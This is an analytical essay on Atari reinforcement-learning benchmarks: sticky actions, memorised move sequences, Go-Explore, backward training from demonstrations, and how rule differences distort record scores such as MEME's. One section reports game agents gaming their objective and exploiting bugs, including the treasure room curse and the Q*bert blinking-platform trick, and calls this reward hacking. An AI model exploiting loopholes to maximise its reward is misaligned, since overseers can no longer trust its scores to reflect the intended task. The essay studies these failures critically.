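Hausknecht and Stone had written that forced randomness from outside the game will "necessarily degrade the performance" of a learning agent. This is nearly right if performance means the best possible score. In a deterministic game, each sequence of performed actions has a fixed score. With sticky actions, even a perfect player gets a mixture of sequences, and their average score can't be higher than the score of the best one. Sticky actions can therefore lower the highest achievable average or leave it unchanged.

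Actual agents are usually far from that limit, so sticky actions can raise or lower their scores. *Dopamine*, a software framework for experiments with such agents, has sticky actions on by default, but users can turn them off by changing one line. The paper *Dopamine* (2018) compares DQN and Rainbow with and without them. Sticky actions typically lowered scores, but Rainbow seems to have done better with them on *Space Invaders*. They cannot have made the game easier, so either they helped Rainbow learn or the runs differed by chance. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN in both settings.

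Machado and colleagues also ran DQN and the linear learner on 60 games with sticky actions, for up to 200 million frames, and compared the results with published scores. They noticed lower scores for the two learners on only three games, *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Pong*. In *Breakout* and *Pong*, the player has to move a paddle to exactly the right place before the ball arrives, so it makes sense that small delays would lower scores.

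The size of the effect cannot be determined from these scores. DQN averaged 35 on *Breakout* after 200 million frames, whereas in 2013 it averaged 168 after far less training. But the new runs also used a different frame skip and gave the agent all 18 actions. DQN's average on *Breakout* had been 75 after 50 million frames, and the runs differed widely by the end, so unstable learning explains at least part of the low final score.

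On most games, sticky actions therefore come close to meeting the requirement that games should not become harder, but they probably fail to meet it on some. Machado and colleagues claim only that sticky actions keep the loss of control to a minimum. When an agent scores less with sticky actions, the drop can't be attributed entirely to memorisation, because some of it may come from slightly worse controls.

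### The previous action as hidden information

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is *Markov*, meaning that the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Sticky actions break this assumption if "state" means only the state of the game, because the next frame may also depend on the action the emulator executed on the previous frame.

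Adding the previous action to the state repairs it. Write the combined state as $(s_t, A_{t-1})$ and let $f$ be the game's own fixed rule. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} f(s_t, a_t) & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma \\ f(s_t, A_{t-1}) & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

and everything on the right is known from the combined state and the agent's choice. This is why Machado and colleagues wanted the noise to depend on only one earlier action. With a random delay, the state would also have to include how much of the delay is left.

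In the manual by Machado and colleagues, the function that sends an action to the game returns only the reward, so the agent does not learn directly which action the ALE performed. An agent with a frame skip of 4 can still be almost certain, because its last choice has taken effect by the time of its next decision in at least 255 cases out of 256. An agent that chooses a new action on every frame can be only 75% sure. DQN's network receives only the last four screens, not its past choices. In most games, the movement on those screens reveals much of what the player was doing, and a designer can easily add the last choice as another input.

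### Records with the wrong action in them

Sticky actions also raise Hausknecht and Stone's worry about false records. DQN's replay memory stores the action the agent chose. If the agent chose "fire" but the emulator repeated "right" for the first two frames, the memory still records "fire".

Recording the chosen action rather than the performed one does little harm to DQN, because DQN estimates the value of *choosing* an action. Suppose that a jump earns 10 points if it starts on time and nothing if it starts late. With a stickiness of 0.25, the jump is on time three times out of four, so the records average 7.5 points, which is what the agent can expect the next time it chooses to jump. If the emulator recorded the performed actions instead, the records for "jump" would average 10, and the agent would overestimate the value of choosing to jump.

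The records cause more trouble for a program that has to learn what the joystick does, for example to predict the next frame from the current one. A quarter of its examples from the first frame after a change of action would pair the new action with the effect of the old one. Such a program would benefit if the ALE reported which action it performed.

### Artificial noise

Sticky actions, which are not part of any Atari game, make the timing of moves unpredictable, as it is when a person plays on the original console. But they don't reproduce the unpredictable time a person waits at the title screen. In a game that advances its random-number register once per frame whatever the player does, the register holds the same value on frame 900 of every episode. If that value decides where the next enemy appears, the enemy appears in the same place at the same time, however late the agent's moves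 were.

An agent could therefore still memorize some of a game's seemingly random events. It would have to react to the screen to time its moves precisely, but it could know roughly what was coming.

*STORI* (2025) presents a benchmark that adds randomness to the games themselves. It modifies *Breakout*, *Boxing*, *Gopher* and *Bank Heist*, and it separates randomness that depends on the agent's action from randomness that doesn't. It also has a category for "concept drift", in which a task's rules change over time. Sticky actions belong to the kind that depends on the agent's action, so an agent that copes with them has not been tested on the others. Such a benchmark requires modifying each game separately, whereas the rule Machado and colleagues chose works on any game without changes to its code.

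### Getting the same noise twice

Experiments in the ALE remain easy to reproduce with sticky actions, because the emulator uses a pseudo-random generator to decide when to repeat an action. The "random" events in the games are pseudo-random too. A researcher who starts the generator from the same seed and sends the same actions gets the same repeats on the same frames. The example programs in the manual by Machado and colleagues set the seed to 123 before they load the game.

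Sticky actions need a random number generator separate from the agent's. If they shared one, an extra draw by the agent would shift every later draw, so a small change to the agent would also change when actions are repeated. According to the manual, an agent's random choices should no longer affect sticky actions since version 0.5.0.

Later software is seeded with similar care. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env* derives two seeds from the user's, one for random frame skips and one for the ALE. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.utils.wrappers.sticky_action*, written for games with several agents, gives the noise its own random stream. If the game and the noise both started the same kind of generator from the same seed, they would get identical numbers, and the noise could become linked to events in the game.

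Seeding can also make the game deterministic again. If a researcher resets the random number generator to the same seed at the start of every episode, the same actions always produce the same results, and the Brute could build up a script that accounts for every delayed action. The researcher can avoid this by setting the seed once, at the start of the experiment, and letting the generator run on from one episode to the next. The experiment is then still reproducible, but the agent gets different noise in each episode.

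## Exploits that survive random noise, 2018 to 2021

Sticky actions make a stored list of moves nearly useless, but they only test the finished agent. They don't restrict how researchers search for a good way to play, or separate points earned by playing well from points earned through a bug in the game. Between 2018 and 2021, agents reached very high scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Q\*bert* in ways that sticky actions were not designed to prevent.

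### Learning *Montezuma's Revenge* from the end

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) estimate that random moves earn a reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* about once every half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen taught their agent the game from the end backwards, using a recording of one 15-minute game worth 71,500 points. They made the recording with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. Training started from a saved state near the end of the recording. Once at least a fifth of the agent's attempts from there matched the recorded score, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier, so the agent had only a short new stretch to learn. The program repeated this step until the agent could play from the beginning.

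Suppose an agent must take $N$ correct steps along a cliff to reach the only reward, and one of its two actions is fatal at every step. Random search needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to find the reward, or about a million for $N = 20$, while working backwards from a demonstration needs on the order of $N^2$, or 400.

After 50 billion frames of training, the agent scored 74,500 in a game of about 12 minutes. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator had, and it used a key that reappears after enough time has passed. Salimans and Chen had not known about the key, which they call a feature of the game. Using it does not seem to depend on exact repetition, since a player who arrives a few frames late should still find the key.

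They then disturbed the trained agent in three ways:

| Disturbance | Score |
|---|---|
| None (one game) | 74,500 |
| 0 to 30 idle actions at the start | At least 71,500 in most games |
| Random actions 1% of the time | 8,400 on average |
| Sticky actions, ς = 0.25 | 10,000 on average |

This agent lost more than 85% of its score under sticky actions, but tests with random starts showed almost no sign of a problem. It would therefore have looked reliable under the test rules common before 2017.

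However, the agent chose its actions with a little randomness and used a different frame skip from the recording, so it was not replaying a list of moves and could rarely retrace the demonstration exactly. It had probably learned to react well in situations close to one route through the game, and a single late jump could take it out of those situations. Salimans and Chen also noticed informally that the same disturbances lower human scores on this game, though by less, so some of the drop in the agent's score comes from the harder controls.

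### Go-Explore searches first and adds noise later

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for a human demonstration. The program, developed at Uber AI Labs, finds its own demonstrations in a deterministic game and then trains a network to play when random noise is added.

Ecoffet and colleagues blame two problems for the poor results of earlier exploration methods, many of which, like A3C+, give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The first problem is "detachment". If the agent finds two promising areas and explores one for a while, it may forget how to get back to the other, and it has already used up the bonus along the way. The second is "derailment", in which the agent tries to return to a distant state, but its random exploratory moves kill it or lead it astray before it arrives.

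Go-Explore's first phase avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each frame to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, and frames that look identical at that size count as one *cell*. For each cell, the archive holds the moves that led there, the saved state of the emulator and the score so far. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells it has rarely visited.
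2. Restore the saved state, which puts the game back exactly where it was.
3. Play at random for 100 decisions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new route scores more, or scores the same in fewer moves.

Like the Brute, Go-Explore's first phase uses no neural network and outputs an open-loop list of moves. It differs from the Brute in merging similar situations and jumping straight to any of them instead of replaying the game from the start. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the Brute had scored 2,500, its lists averaged 57,439 points, although a bug inflated some of those scores.

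The second phase turns these lists into a policy that can cope with noise. It uses Salimans and Chen's backward training, but with random starts and sticky actions on throughout. Training from a single list worked in 40% of attempts. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave the agent ten lists from different searches, all five attempts succeeded.

The finished networks did more than repeat their demonstrations. In one set of runs on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the demonstrations were lists of moves that ended at the third level, but the networks completed an average of 49.7 levels. This is modest generalisation, because levels after the third are nearly identical apart from the timing of hazards such as laser beams. On *Pitfall!*, the networks averaged 59,494 points, compared with 45,643 for the best demonstration.

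### The argument over deterministic training

Uber announced Go-Explore in a November 2018 blog post and claimed it had "solved" *Montezuma's Revenge*. The only randomness in the tests behind the post was a random number of idle actions, up to 30, at the start of each game. Salimans and Chen's results show that an agent can pass such a test on *Montezuma's Revenge* and still lose most of its score with sticky actions. In the 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues also trained and tested the final networks with sticky actions, and the scores remained very high.

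The announcement also started a debate over whether an agent should be allowed to restore saved states during training. Better test scores could not settle the debate, because it was about how the agent found its solution.

Ecoffet and colleagues reply that some problems have a usable simulator and others don't. A robot that has to find survivors after a disaster will probably learn in a simulator first, since learning on the real machine is slow and can damage it. Engineers can make a simulator deterministic and restore its state at will. If the finished robot works reliably, Ecoffet and colleagues see no principled reason to care whether its training included noise. Without a usable simulator, the agent has to cope with randomness from the start. They propose a separate Atari benchmark for each kind of problem and limit their own claims to the first kind.

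This argument defends the method well, but it is less convincing as a defence of the comparison with earlier agents. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that most of those agents had to handle randomness throughout training. Go-Explore's score without game knowledge was almost four times the previous record, but part of that lead came from solving an easier problem.

They also describe a way deterministic search could fail. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy highway, and a bridge offers a safe but longer route. In a deterministic simulator, the cars always come at the same moments, so the search will eventually find a sequence of steps that slips between them. Because this route is shorter, it replaces the one over the bridge. In the second phase, the cars come at slightly different times, so no policy can learn to cross that way reliably. Giving the second phase several demonstrations,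 some of which use the bridge, should help.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports that this was not a major obstacle in its experiments. The results on 11 difficult games are consistent with that. Seven of the final networks scored higher with sticky actions than the deterministic searches had averaged without them, one scored the same, and three scored lower. The largest proportional loss was on *Gravitar*, where the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588. Some of the routes the search found in that game may have relied on exact timing, or the second phase may have failed to learn them.

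### Scores with and without knowledge of the game

In some experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the search extra information. The cells recorded the character's position and room instead of shrunken pictures, and on *Montezuma's Revenge* they also recorded the level and the keys the character was holding. Hand-written code extracted this information from the screen. In both games, it could find the character by looking for pixels with a red value of exactly 228. The final networks of the two-phase version took only the screen as input, but the search behind them had used knowledge that most agents have to learn.

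These are the average scores of the finished agents. The 2019 tests combined sticky actions with random starts, and the 2021 tests used sticky actions. The 2021 figures come from the preprint of the paper that *Nature* published that year.

| Version | Game knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, two phases | No | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019, two phases | Yes | 666,474 | 59,494 |
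| 2021, two phases | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021, two phases | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, without saved states | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |

*Pitfall!* is especially hard to explore because it has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Ordinary learning agents learn to stand still because that is safest. In 2019, the search without game knowledge reached 22 rooms and never scored. The 2021 version adjusted the size and shading of its downscaled images during the search, and its final networks scored slightly more than the average human.

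Even with game knowledge, the second phase's networks could not learn full-length *Pitfall!* routes in 2019, possibly because many rooms look alike but call for different moves. The searches had found routes worth about 70,000 points, and Ecoffet and colleagues had to cut these routes roughly in half.

The scores above a million on *Montezuma's Revenge* show that an agent is extremely reliable, but most of the points come from repeating what it could already do. An agent that can reliably complete the third level can keep playing nearly identical levels until the episode ends. The usual limit of 400,000 frames, or almost two hours, held these scores down. Without it, the best agent in 2019 played for 28.7 hours and scored 18,003,200. The human record at the time was 1,219,200.

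The version without saved states answers the objection about training most directly. Its network learned to follow a stored route from cell to cell, so it could return to a promising place by playing, despite noise. With the same kind of game knowledge, it scored about an eighteenth as much as the two-phase version on *Montezuma's Revenge* and a fifth as much on *Pitfall!*. The two versions also differed in their training settings, and its scores were still rising when training stopped, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the saved states. Its 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* were still over eight times the best earlier score with sticky actions, 11,618, so the basic idea of returning before exploring does not depend on a deterministic game.

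### Superhuman lists of moves for every game

The first phase of Go-Explore also gives the best available measure of how well an agent can score by memorising moves. Ecoffet and colleagues ran it on 55 games in 2021, without game knowledge or sticky actions, and for each game it found a list of moves that outscored the average human. On 46 of the games, the list also outscored the best learning agent that researchers had tested with sticky actions.

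| Game | List of moves | Best learner, sticky actions | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 774 | 637 | 31 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 456,123 | 9,901 | 6,952 |
| Seaquest | 539,456 | 64,985 | 42,055 |
| Space Invaders | 93,147 | 24,183 | 1,669 |
| Enduro | 1,031 | 2,338 | 861 |
| Phoenix | 19,200 | 148,840 | 7,243 |

A better search found a list of moves that scored 774 on *Breakout*, although the poor scores of the noise-only NEAT networks had suggested that a high score there required reacting to the ball. So a high score in the deterministic ALE cannot by itself rule out memorising on any of these games. DQN still probably did not memorise its games, since it had no saved states to return to.

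### A bug worth a million points in *Q\*bert*

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with an *evolution strategy* and found two strange ways of scoring on *Q\*bert*. An evolution strategy is a very simple trial-and-error method. It starts from one network with about 1.7 million weights, makes 798 copies with small random changes, lets each copy play one game, and moves the weights towards those of the 50 best. The researchers did not clip rewards or end episodes when the agent lost a life. They wanted the agent to be able to learn strategies that span several lives.

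In one strategy, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one, so it can keep repeating the trick. Like dying on purpose in *Road Runner*, this uses the ordinary rules of the game, and life-loss termination would have removed the reason to learn it.

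Only the other strategy relies on what Chrabaszcz and colleagues call an "in-game bug". The agent completes the first level and then hops from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game does not advance to the next level. The platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to almost a million before the time limit ends the episode.

The exploit was rare and unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks for the full time, and their average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. Only the first average is high enough to include million-point games. Each network was tested on 30 games with up to 30 idle actions at the start, and the network that had found the bug scored low in 22 of them. If the other eight games earned nearly all the points, they averaged about 987,000 each. This network's mean score is therefore not representative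 of any single game it played, and its median score was low.

The random starts caught this network, but on *Q\*bert* they often had no effect on the score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested two evolution strategies, each with three networks at two stages of training. In nine of these twelve tests, the network got the same score in all 30 games; one scored 12,775 every time. In these nine tests, thirty games gave little more information about the score than one. Either the delay changed nothing in the part of the game the networks reached, or their play happened to cancel its effect.

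### What sticky actions can and cannot detect

Memorising, searching in a deterministic game and exploiting a bug are easy to confuse, since each can produce a score that seems too good to be true. They respond differently to noise:

| What the agent's score relies on | Example | Result with sticky actions in testing |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised sequence | The Brute; the lists from Go-Explore's first phase | The score collapses, unless the timing hardly matters |
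| A deterministic search, followed by training with noise | The finished Go-Explore networks | The score holds up |
| A bug in the game | The blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* | Depends on how precise the moves must be |

Go-Explore could still return to a cell even if sticky actions were added to its search phase as well. The noise would stop it from getting there by replaying its moves, but it could restore a saved state instead. Researchers who object to such returns need a separate rule against saved states.

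A score can rely on both a memorised action sequence and a bug in the game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the last room of each level holds treasure, and the game normally moves the player to the next level after a while. A particular sequence of moves triggers a bug, the "treasure room curse", that leaves the player there indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Without game knowledge, the first phase of Go-Explore solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those 57 the highest-scoring action sequence used this bug. Sticky actions would have disrupted these sequences, but a network trained from them with noise might have learned to trigger the bug reliably.

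Ecoffet and colleagues removed the action lists that used the bug before the second phase to avoid inflated scores, so nobody knows whether the exploit would have survived random noise. A player caught in the bug can never reach the next level, so they discarded every list that ended below the highest level in the archive.

For *Q\*bert*, the evidence is indirect because Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested only with random starts. The million-point trick failed in most games that began with a short delay, so sticky actions would probably have stopped that network from using it too. Luring the enemy off the edge seems less sensitive to noise, because the agent only has to jump while the enemy is near, and a delay of a frame or two should rarely matter. If so, sticky actions would hide the million-point bug but not the luring trick, which is odd but legal. The reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge*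 also needs no exact timing.

### Whether these cases are specification gaming

*Specification gaming* means satisfying a stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Ecoffet and colleagues use the related term "reward hacking" when an agent maximises its reward through unintended behaviour, such as a household robot knocking over furniture on its way to the coffee machine.

The treasure room curse is the clearest case of an exploit that sticky actions did not address. The search optimized only for game points, and in almost nine out of ten successful runs, the best way it found to score was to stop progressing through the game. The researchers had to write a filter for this one bug. On this reading, the history of the ALE is a series of similar repairs, such as the rule change that stopped the Brute from earning points by replaying actions.

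However, there is a good case against extending the idea to determinism. The Brute and the noise-only NEAT networks were deliberate tests of memorising, so they did what their designers intended. Sticky actions also did not change the objective, since a point is worth the same with or without them. They made the test better at distinguishing between kinds of agent. Above all, DQN, the learning method that made the benchmark famous, scored about as well with sticky actions as without them in Machado and colleagues' experiment.

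That result covers five games and one algorithm, and none of the five was as hard to explore as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Salimans and Chen's agent used a standard learning algorithm and lost most of its score. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues left out results tested only with idle starts when they worked out the previous record for each game, because of evidence that sticky actions can lower scores substantially. It is therefore too generous to say that mainstream learners never benefited from determinism. But an agent that fails when its timing is slightly off may have learned too narrowly, a common weakness in machine learning, without having found a loophole.

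The term "specification gaming" suits the bugs better, but it depends on what the designers intended, and researchers have not been consistent about that. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded the treasure room curse but deliberately let their agent teleport in *Pitfall!*, where a character who enters a room from the right and dies comes back on the left, past any hazards in between. Salimans and Chen welcomed the reappearing key as a discovery. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described the *Q\*bert* bug and kept its points in their published average.

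## Record scores and the rules behind them, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, researchers could turn sticky actions on or off with a single setting, but many of the best-known Atari scores were still set without them. To find out how much those scores depended on determinism, researchers have to train the same agent with and without sticky actions and change nothing else. DeepMind published such a comparison on all 57 games in 2022. Most other pairs of scores differ in several rules at once.

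### Rules that change the ranking

In *Dopamine*'s tests, Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without sticky actions. The tests also included C51 and IQN (implicit quantile networks), two agents that predict a range of possible returns, whereas DQN predicts only the average. Changing several rules together altered the agents' ranking on *Seaquest*. Under the rules of the original papers, C51 was far ahead of the others and Rainbow beat IQN, but under Dopamine's default rules, IQN led from early in training. The ranking on *Space Invaders* stayed the same.

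Settings other than sticky actions may have reversed the order. The default rules also changed how often C51 and IQN refreshed their target networks and how much they played before learning. For Rainbow, only two of the seven settings that *Dopamine* lists were different: sticky actions, and whether losing a life ends a training episode. *Dopamine* also tested the life rule by itself and found that it could change reported scores dramatically, though it mattered less for DQN. The life rule, which only helps training, may therefore have affected the ranking more than sticky actions, the rule against memorising.

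### One agent on 57 games, with and without noise

DeepMind's Agent57 was the first agent to beat the average human on all 57 games. It learns 32 policies that give different weights to distant rewards and to a bonus for unfamiliar situations, and it chooses among them based on their recent scores. It needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to beat the average human on the last game.

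*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor called MEME that needed 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. The most helpful change was to the target network. DQN computes its targets from an old copy of the network, which slows the spread of new information. MEME computes them from the current network. To keep learning stable, it ignores any update that would push an estimate further from the old copy's estimate when the two already differ by more than a set amount.

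MEME's main results come from games without sticky actions. Kapturowski and colleagues then repeated the experiment with sticky actions in both training and testing. In the table, the 5th percentile is the human-normalised score that MEME exceeded on 95% of the games.

| Measure | 200 million frames, no sticky actions | 200 million, sticky | 1 billion frames, no sticky actions | 1 billion, sticky |
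|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human | 54 | 54 | 57 | 57 |
| Mean | 3,305% | 2,968% | 4,087% | 3,463% |
| Median | 848% | 831% | 1,185% | 1,074% |
| 5th percentile | 100% | 104% | 119% | 119% |

After a billion frames, MEME's mean score was 15% lower with sticky actions than without them, and its median score was 9% lower. It also needed 505 million frames instead of 390 million to pass the human baseline on every game.

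Kapturowski and colleagues call the drop in the mean slight and say that MEME "does not exploit the determinism" of the original benchmark. Their evidence is that MEME still beats the human on every game. This is weak evidence because MEME's typical score is more than ten times the human's, so it could lose most of its points and still beat the human.

After a billion frames, MEME scored lower with sticky actions on 41 of the 57 games and higher on 16. If sticky actions made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 such comparisons. The median change was a drop of about 7% in game score, and on 13 games the score fell by more than a fifth.

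| Game | No sticky actions | Sticky actions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfall! | 46,735 | 7,821 | −83% |
| Chopper Command | 912,225 | 181,574 | −80% |
| Centipede | 245,892 | 63,793 | −74% |
| Breakout | 831 | 476 | −43% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 12,437 | 9,429 | −24% |
| Space Invaders | 57,828 | 52,255 | −10% |
| Video Pinball | 617,641 | 759,285 | +23% |
| Road Runner | 399,512 | 543,316 | +36% |
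| Amidar | 14,369 | 20,777 | +45% |

### Why MEME lost points

MEME's largest losses with sticky actions did not include the games where memorising is known to work well, which suggests that it had not mainly been replaying sequences. On *Video Pinball*, where networks that saw only noise had scored 426,194, MEME did better with sticky actions. On *Space Invaders*, another game where those networks did well, its score fell 10%, which is small enough to be chance given how much the runs varied. It also improved on *Amidar*, where five earlier agents had lost at least four-fifths of their points when they started from unfamiliar positions.

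The loss on *Breakout* is much too large to be chance. Without sticky actions, MEME's runs averaged 831 points and typically differed by only a few points. With them, the average was 476, down from 521 after 200 million frames. A paddle that moves late misses the ball, so worse controls are a natural explanation. But they can't fully explain the results across games, because MEME lost nothing on *Pong*, which also depends on paddle position.

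MEME's result on *Centipede* is harder to explain. It lost three-quarters of its score, but Go-Explore scored 1,422,628 with sticky actions, over 22 times as much as MEME. Go-Explore had ten times as many frames and could return to saved states, so the two agents are not directly comparable. Its score still shows that much higher scores are possible with sticky actions and that MEME did not learn how to get them.

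Kapturowski and colleagues attribute the drop in the mean to a side effect of sticky actions. Part of MEME's bonus for unfamiliar situations depends on a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the screen, and sticky actions mislabel some of its training examples. The team expects the drop to be smaller with a version of sticky actions that keeps the labels correct, but did not test one.

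The drop therefore has at least three possible causes: less opportunity to memorise, harder controls and false records. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 15% each one caused. It also compares agents trained separately under each rule, so it doesn't show how agents trained on the deterministic games would have scored if noise had been added only during testing.

### A single successful run on *Pitfall!*

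MEME's claim to beat the human on all 57 games with sticky actions depends on *Pitfall!*, where it averaged 7,821 points and the human scored 6,464. The standard deviation between its runs was 16,816. For five runs with this average and no negative scores, the largest possible standard deviation is 17,488, which occurs when one run earns all the points. Four runs of about 300 points and one of about 38,000 would give almost exactly the published average and standard deviation.

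Most runs on *Pitfall!* with sticky actions therefore probably scored far below the human. Kapturowski and colleagues average the runs on each game before comparing the result with the human score, so one successful run can lift the average above that score even if the others fall short. The figures for *Chopper Command* look similar and would fit four runs of about 29,000 points and one of about 794,000.

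Without sticky actions, MEME averaged 46,735 on *Pitfall!*, and scores varied too little between runs for a single run to have earned all the points. Determinism may well help here even if the trained agent reacts to the screen. *Pitfall!* offers few rewards, and in a deterministic game an agent that has found one can reach it again by repeating the same moves. With sticky actions, the agent has to learn to reach it despite small delays, perhaps before it has seen the reward often enough to learn from it. But with five or six runs per rule, luck could also explain much of the difference between scores with and without sticky actions.

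An unusual run can distort the deterministic score too. On *Kung-Fu Master*, MEME averaged 476,540 without sticky actions and 208,167 with them, an apparent loss of 56%. The six runs without sticky actions have a standard deviation of 518,480, which would fit one score of about 1.5 million and five of about 265,000. If so, the typical score was only about a fifth lower with sticky actions.

### Which average, and which human

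Kapturowski and colleagues compare MEME with two other DeepMind agents, MuZero and Muesli, after 200 million frames. MuZero and Muesli both learn a model of the game, which MuZero uses to plan ahead.

| Agent | Games above the human | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEME, no sticky actions | 54 | 3,305% | 848% | 100% |
| Muesli | 52 | 2,523% | 1,077% | 15% |
| MuZero | 49 | 2,856% | 1,006% | 28% |

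Muesli has the best median and MEME the best mean. MuZero has a higher mean than Muesli but a lower median. MEME's main strength is that it seldom fails completely, as its 5th percentile shows. MuZero's mean reached 4,998% after 20 billion frames, but its 5th percentile was 0 at that point.

With sticky actions, MEME's mean of 2,968% is 111 percentage points ahead of MuZero's, compared with a lead of 449 points without them. Kapturowski and colleagues use the same published scores for Muesli and MuZero in both comparisons, so at least one comparison must mix scores from games with and without sticky actions. MEME's own mean changed by 337 points between the two settings, so its 111-point lead is too small to establish which agent is better.

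The human reference scores create a similar mismatch. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) still uses human scores of 14.6 for *Pong* and 1,188 for *Venture*, the same figures that van Hasselt and colleagues used in 2016. DeepMind's tests at that time relied on random starts, so the human almost certainly played without sticky actions. An agent that plays with them is compared with a person who had slightly better controls, so its score as a percentage of the human's will be a little too low. The effect is probably small on most games, because testers noticed no lag at a stickiness of 0.25, but Salimans and Chen saw human scores fall on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

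Other changes to the reference matter much more. The human score for *Beam Rider* was 5,775 in DQN's original results and is 16,927 in Lintunen and Machado's. DQN's score of 6,846 was 120% of human performance by the first figure and would be 39% by the second. Longer episodes probably explain part of the increase in the human score.

In 2019, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* proposed comparing agents with the human world record for each game, a far more demanding reference. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average human scores 4,753 and the record that Ecoffet and colleagues cite is 1,219,200. MEME scored 9,429 with sticky actions, which is 198% of the average human score and less than 1% of the record. A world record usually comes from a specialist playing for as long as the game lasts, so an agent limited to 30 minutes has little chance of matching it on games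 where points keep accumulating. The average human score is a fairer comparison under that limit, but beating it does not justify calling an agent "superhuman".

### The rules side by side

Sticky actions are only one of several rules that differ between well-known results:

| Result | Sticky actions | When the player loses a life | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | No | Training episode ends | 5 minutes |
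| Rainbow, 2017 | No | Training episode ends | 30 minutes |
| Machado and colleagues' five games, 2017 | Yes | No signal | 5 minutes |
| MEME, main results, 2022 | No | No signal | 30 minutes |
| MEME, repeated experiment, 2022 | Yes | No signal | 30 minutes |
| Wayfarer, 2026 | Yes | No signal | 30 minutes |
| AtariBench, 2026 | No | A text message reports it | 30 seconds |

A longer time limit can raise a score even if the agent plays no better. An agent that earns 1,000 points a minute and never dies scores 5,000 under a five-minute limit and 30,000 under a 30-minute limit. An agent that always loses its last life within five minutes scores the same under both, so the longer limit favours agents that survive past that point.

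The available actions also differ. Wayfarer, the agent in Lintunen and Machado's paper, gets all 18 actions in every game. The experiments in *Dopamine* use only the actions that have an effect in each game, because the Gym library supplies only those. In *Breakout*, where the paddle moves only sideways, an agent with all 18 actions has to learn that up and down do nothing.

Switching software versions can also change the rules, even if the agent stays the same. A researcher who moves an experiment from the v4 version of a game to v5 and keeps the default settings turns sticky actions on. On a game like *Breakout*, where MEME lost 43%, the researcher could conclude that the new code had broken the agent. A researcher who moves from v5 to v4 could mistake the higher score for a breakthrough.

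An environment's version name doesn't establish which rules were used, because researchers can override the defaults. In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) use the "NoFrameskip" versions, which leave frame skipping to the researcher's own code, and report a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action on every emulated frame. Those details are more informative than the version name. They also add up to 30 idle actions at the start of each game, so their agents face both sticky actions and random starts.

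### When the baselines play under easier rules

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns *options*, skills that last for several decisions, such as going down a ladder. It discovers them by finding features of the game that change slowly during play, such as which part of a maze the character is in, and rewarding itself for increasing or decreasing each one. It has ten options alongside the 18 ordinary actions, and an option lasts five decisions on average.

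Lintunen and Machado tested it on ten games that previous agents had found especially hard. The scores for Rainbow and IQN come from DQN Zoo, a collection of reference versions published by DeepMind. Those agents had random starts instead of sticky actions. They also had information about lives and could use only the actions that matter in each game. Lintunen and Machado acknowledge that these differences may favour the baselines.

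On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the life rule may have hurt Rainbow rather than helped it. Rainbow's published version ends a training episode at each lost life, and Bellemare and colleagues had found that this badly hurt their exploring agent on the same game. If the DQN Zoo version does the same, Rainbow's score of almost zero may be partly due to a rule that discouraged exploration. Wayfarer would probably still be ahead without this rule, since most published agents had also scored close to zero on this game.

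MEME's scores with sticky actions offer a comparison with fewer differences in the rules. Both agents had 200 million frames, no signal for lost lives and a 30-minute limit. These are average scores on seven of the ten games:

| Game | Human | Rainbow, no sticky actions | Wayfarer, sticky actions | MEME, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 16,930 | 5,077 | 54,395 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 4,187 | 2,890 |
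| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −3 | 236 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 34,418 | 90,596 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −29,709 | −3,339 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,935 | 13,124 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 1,619 | 2,318 |

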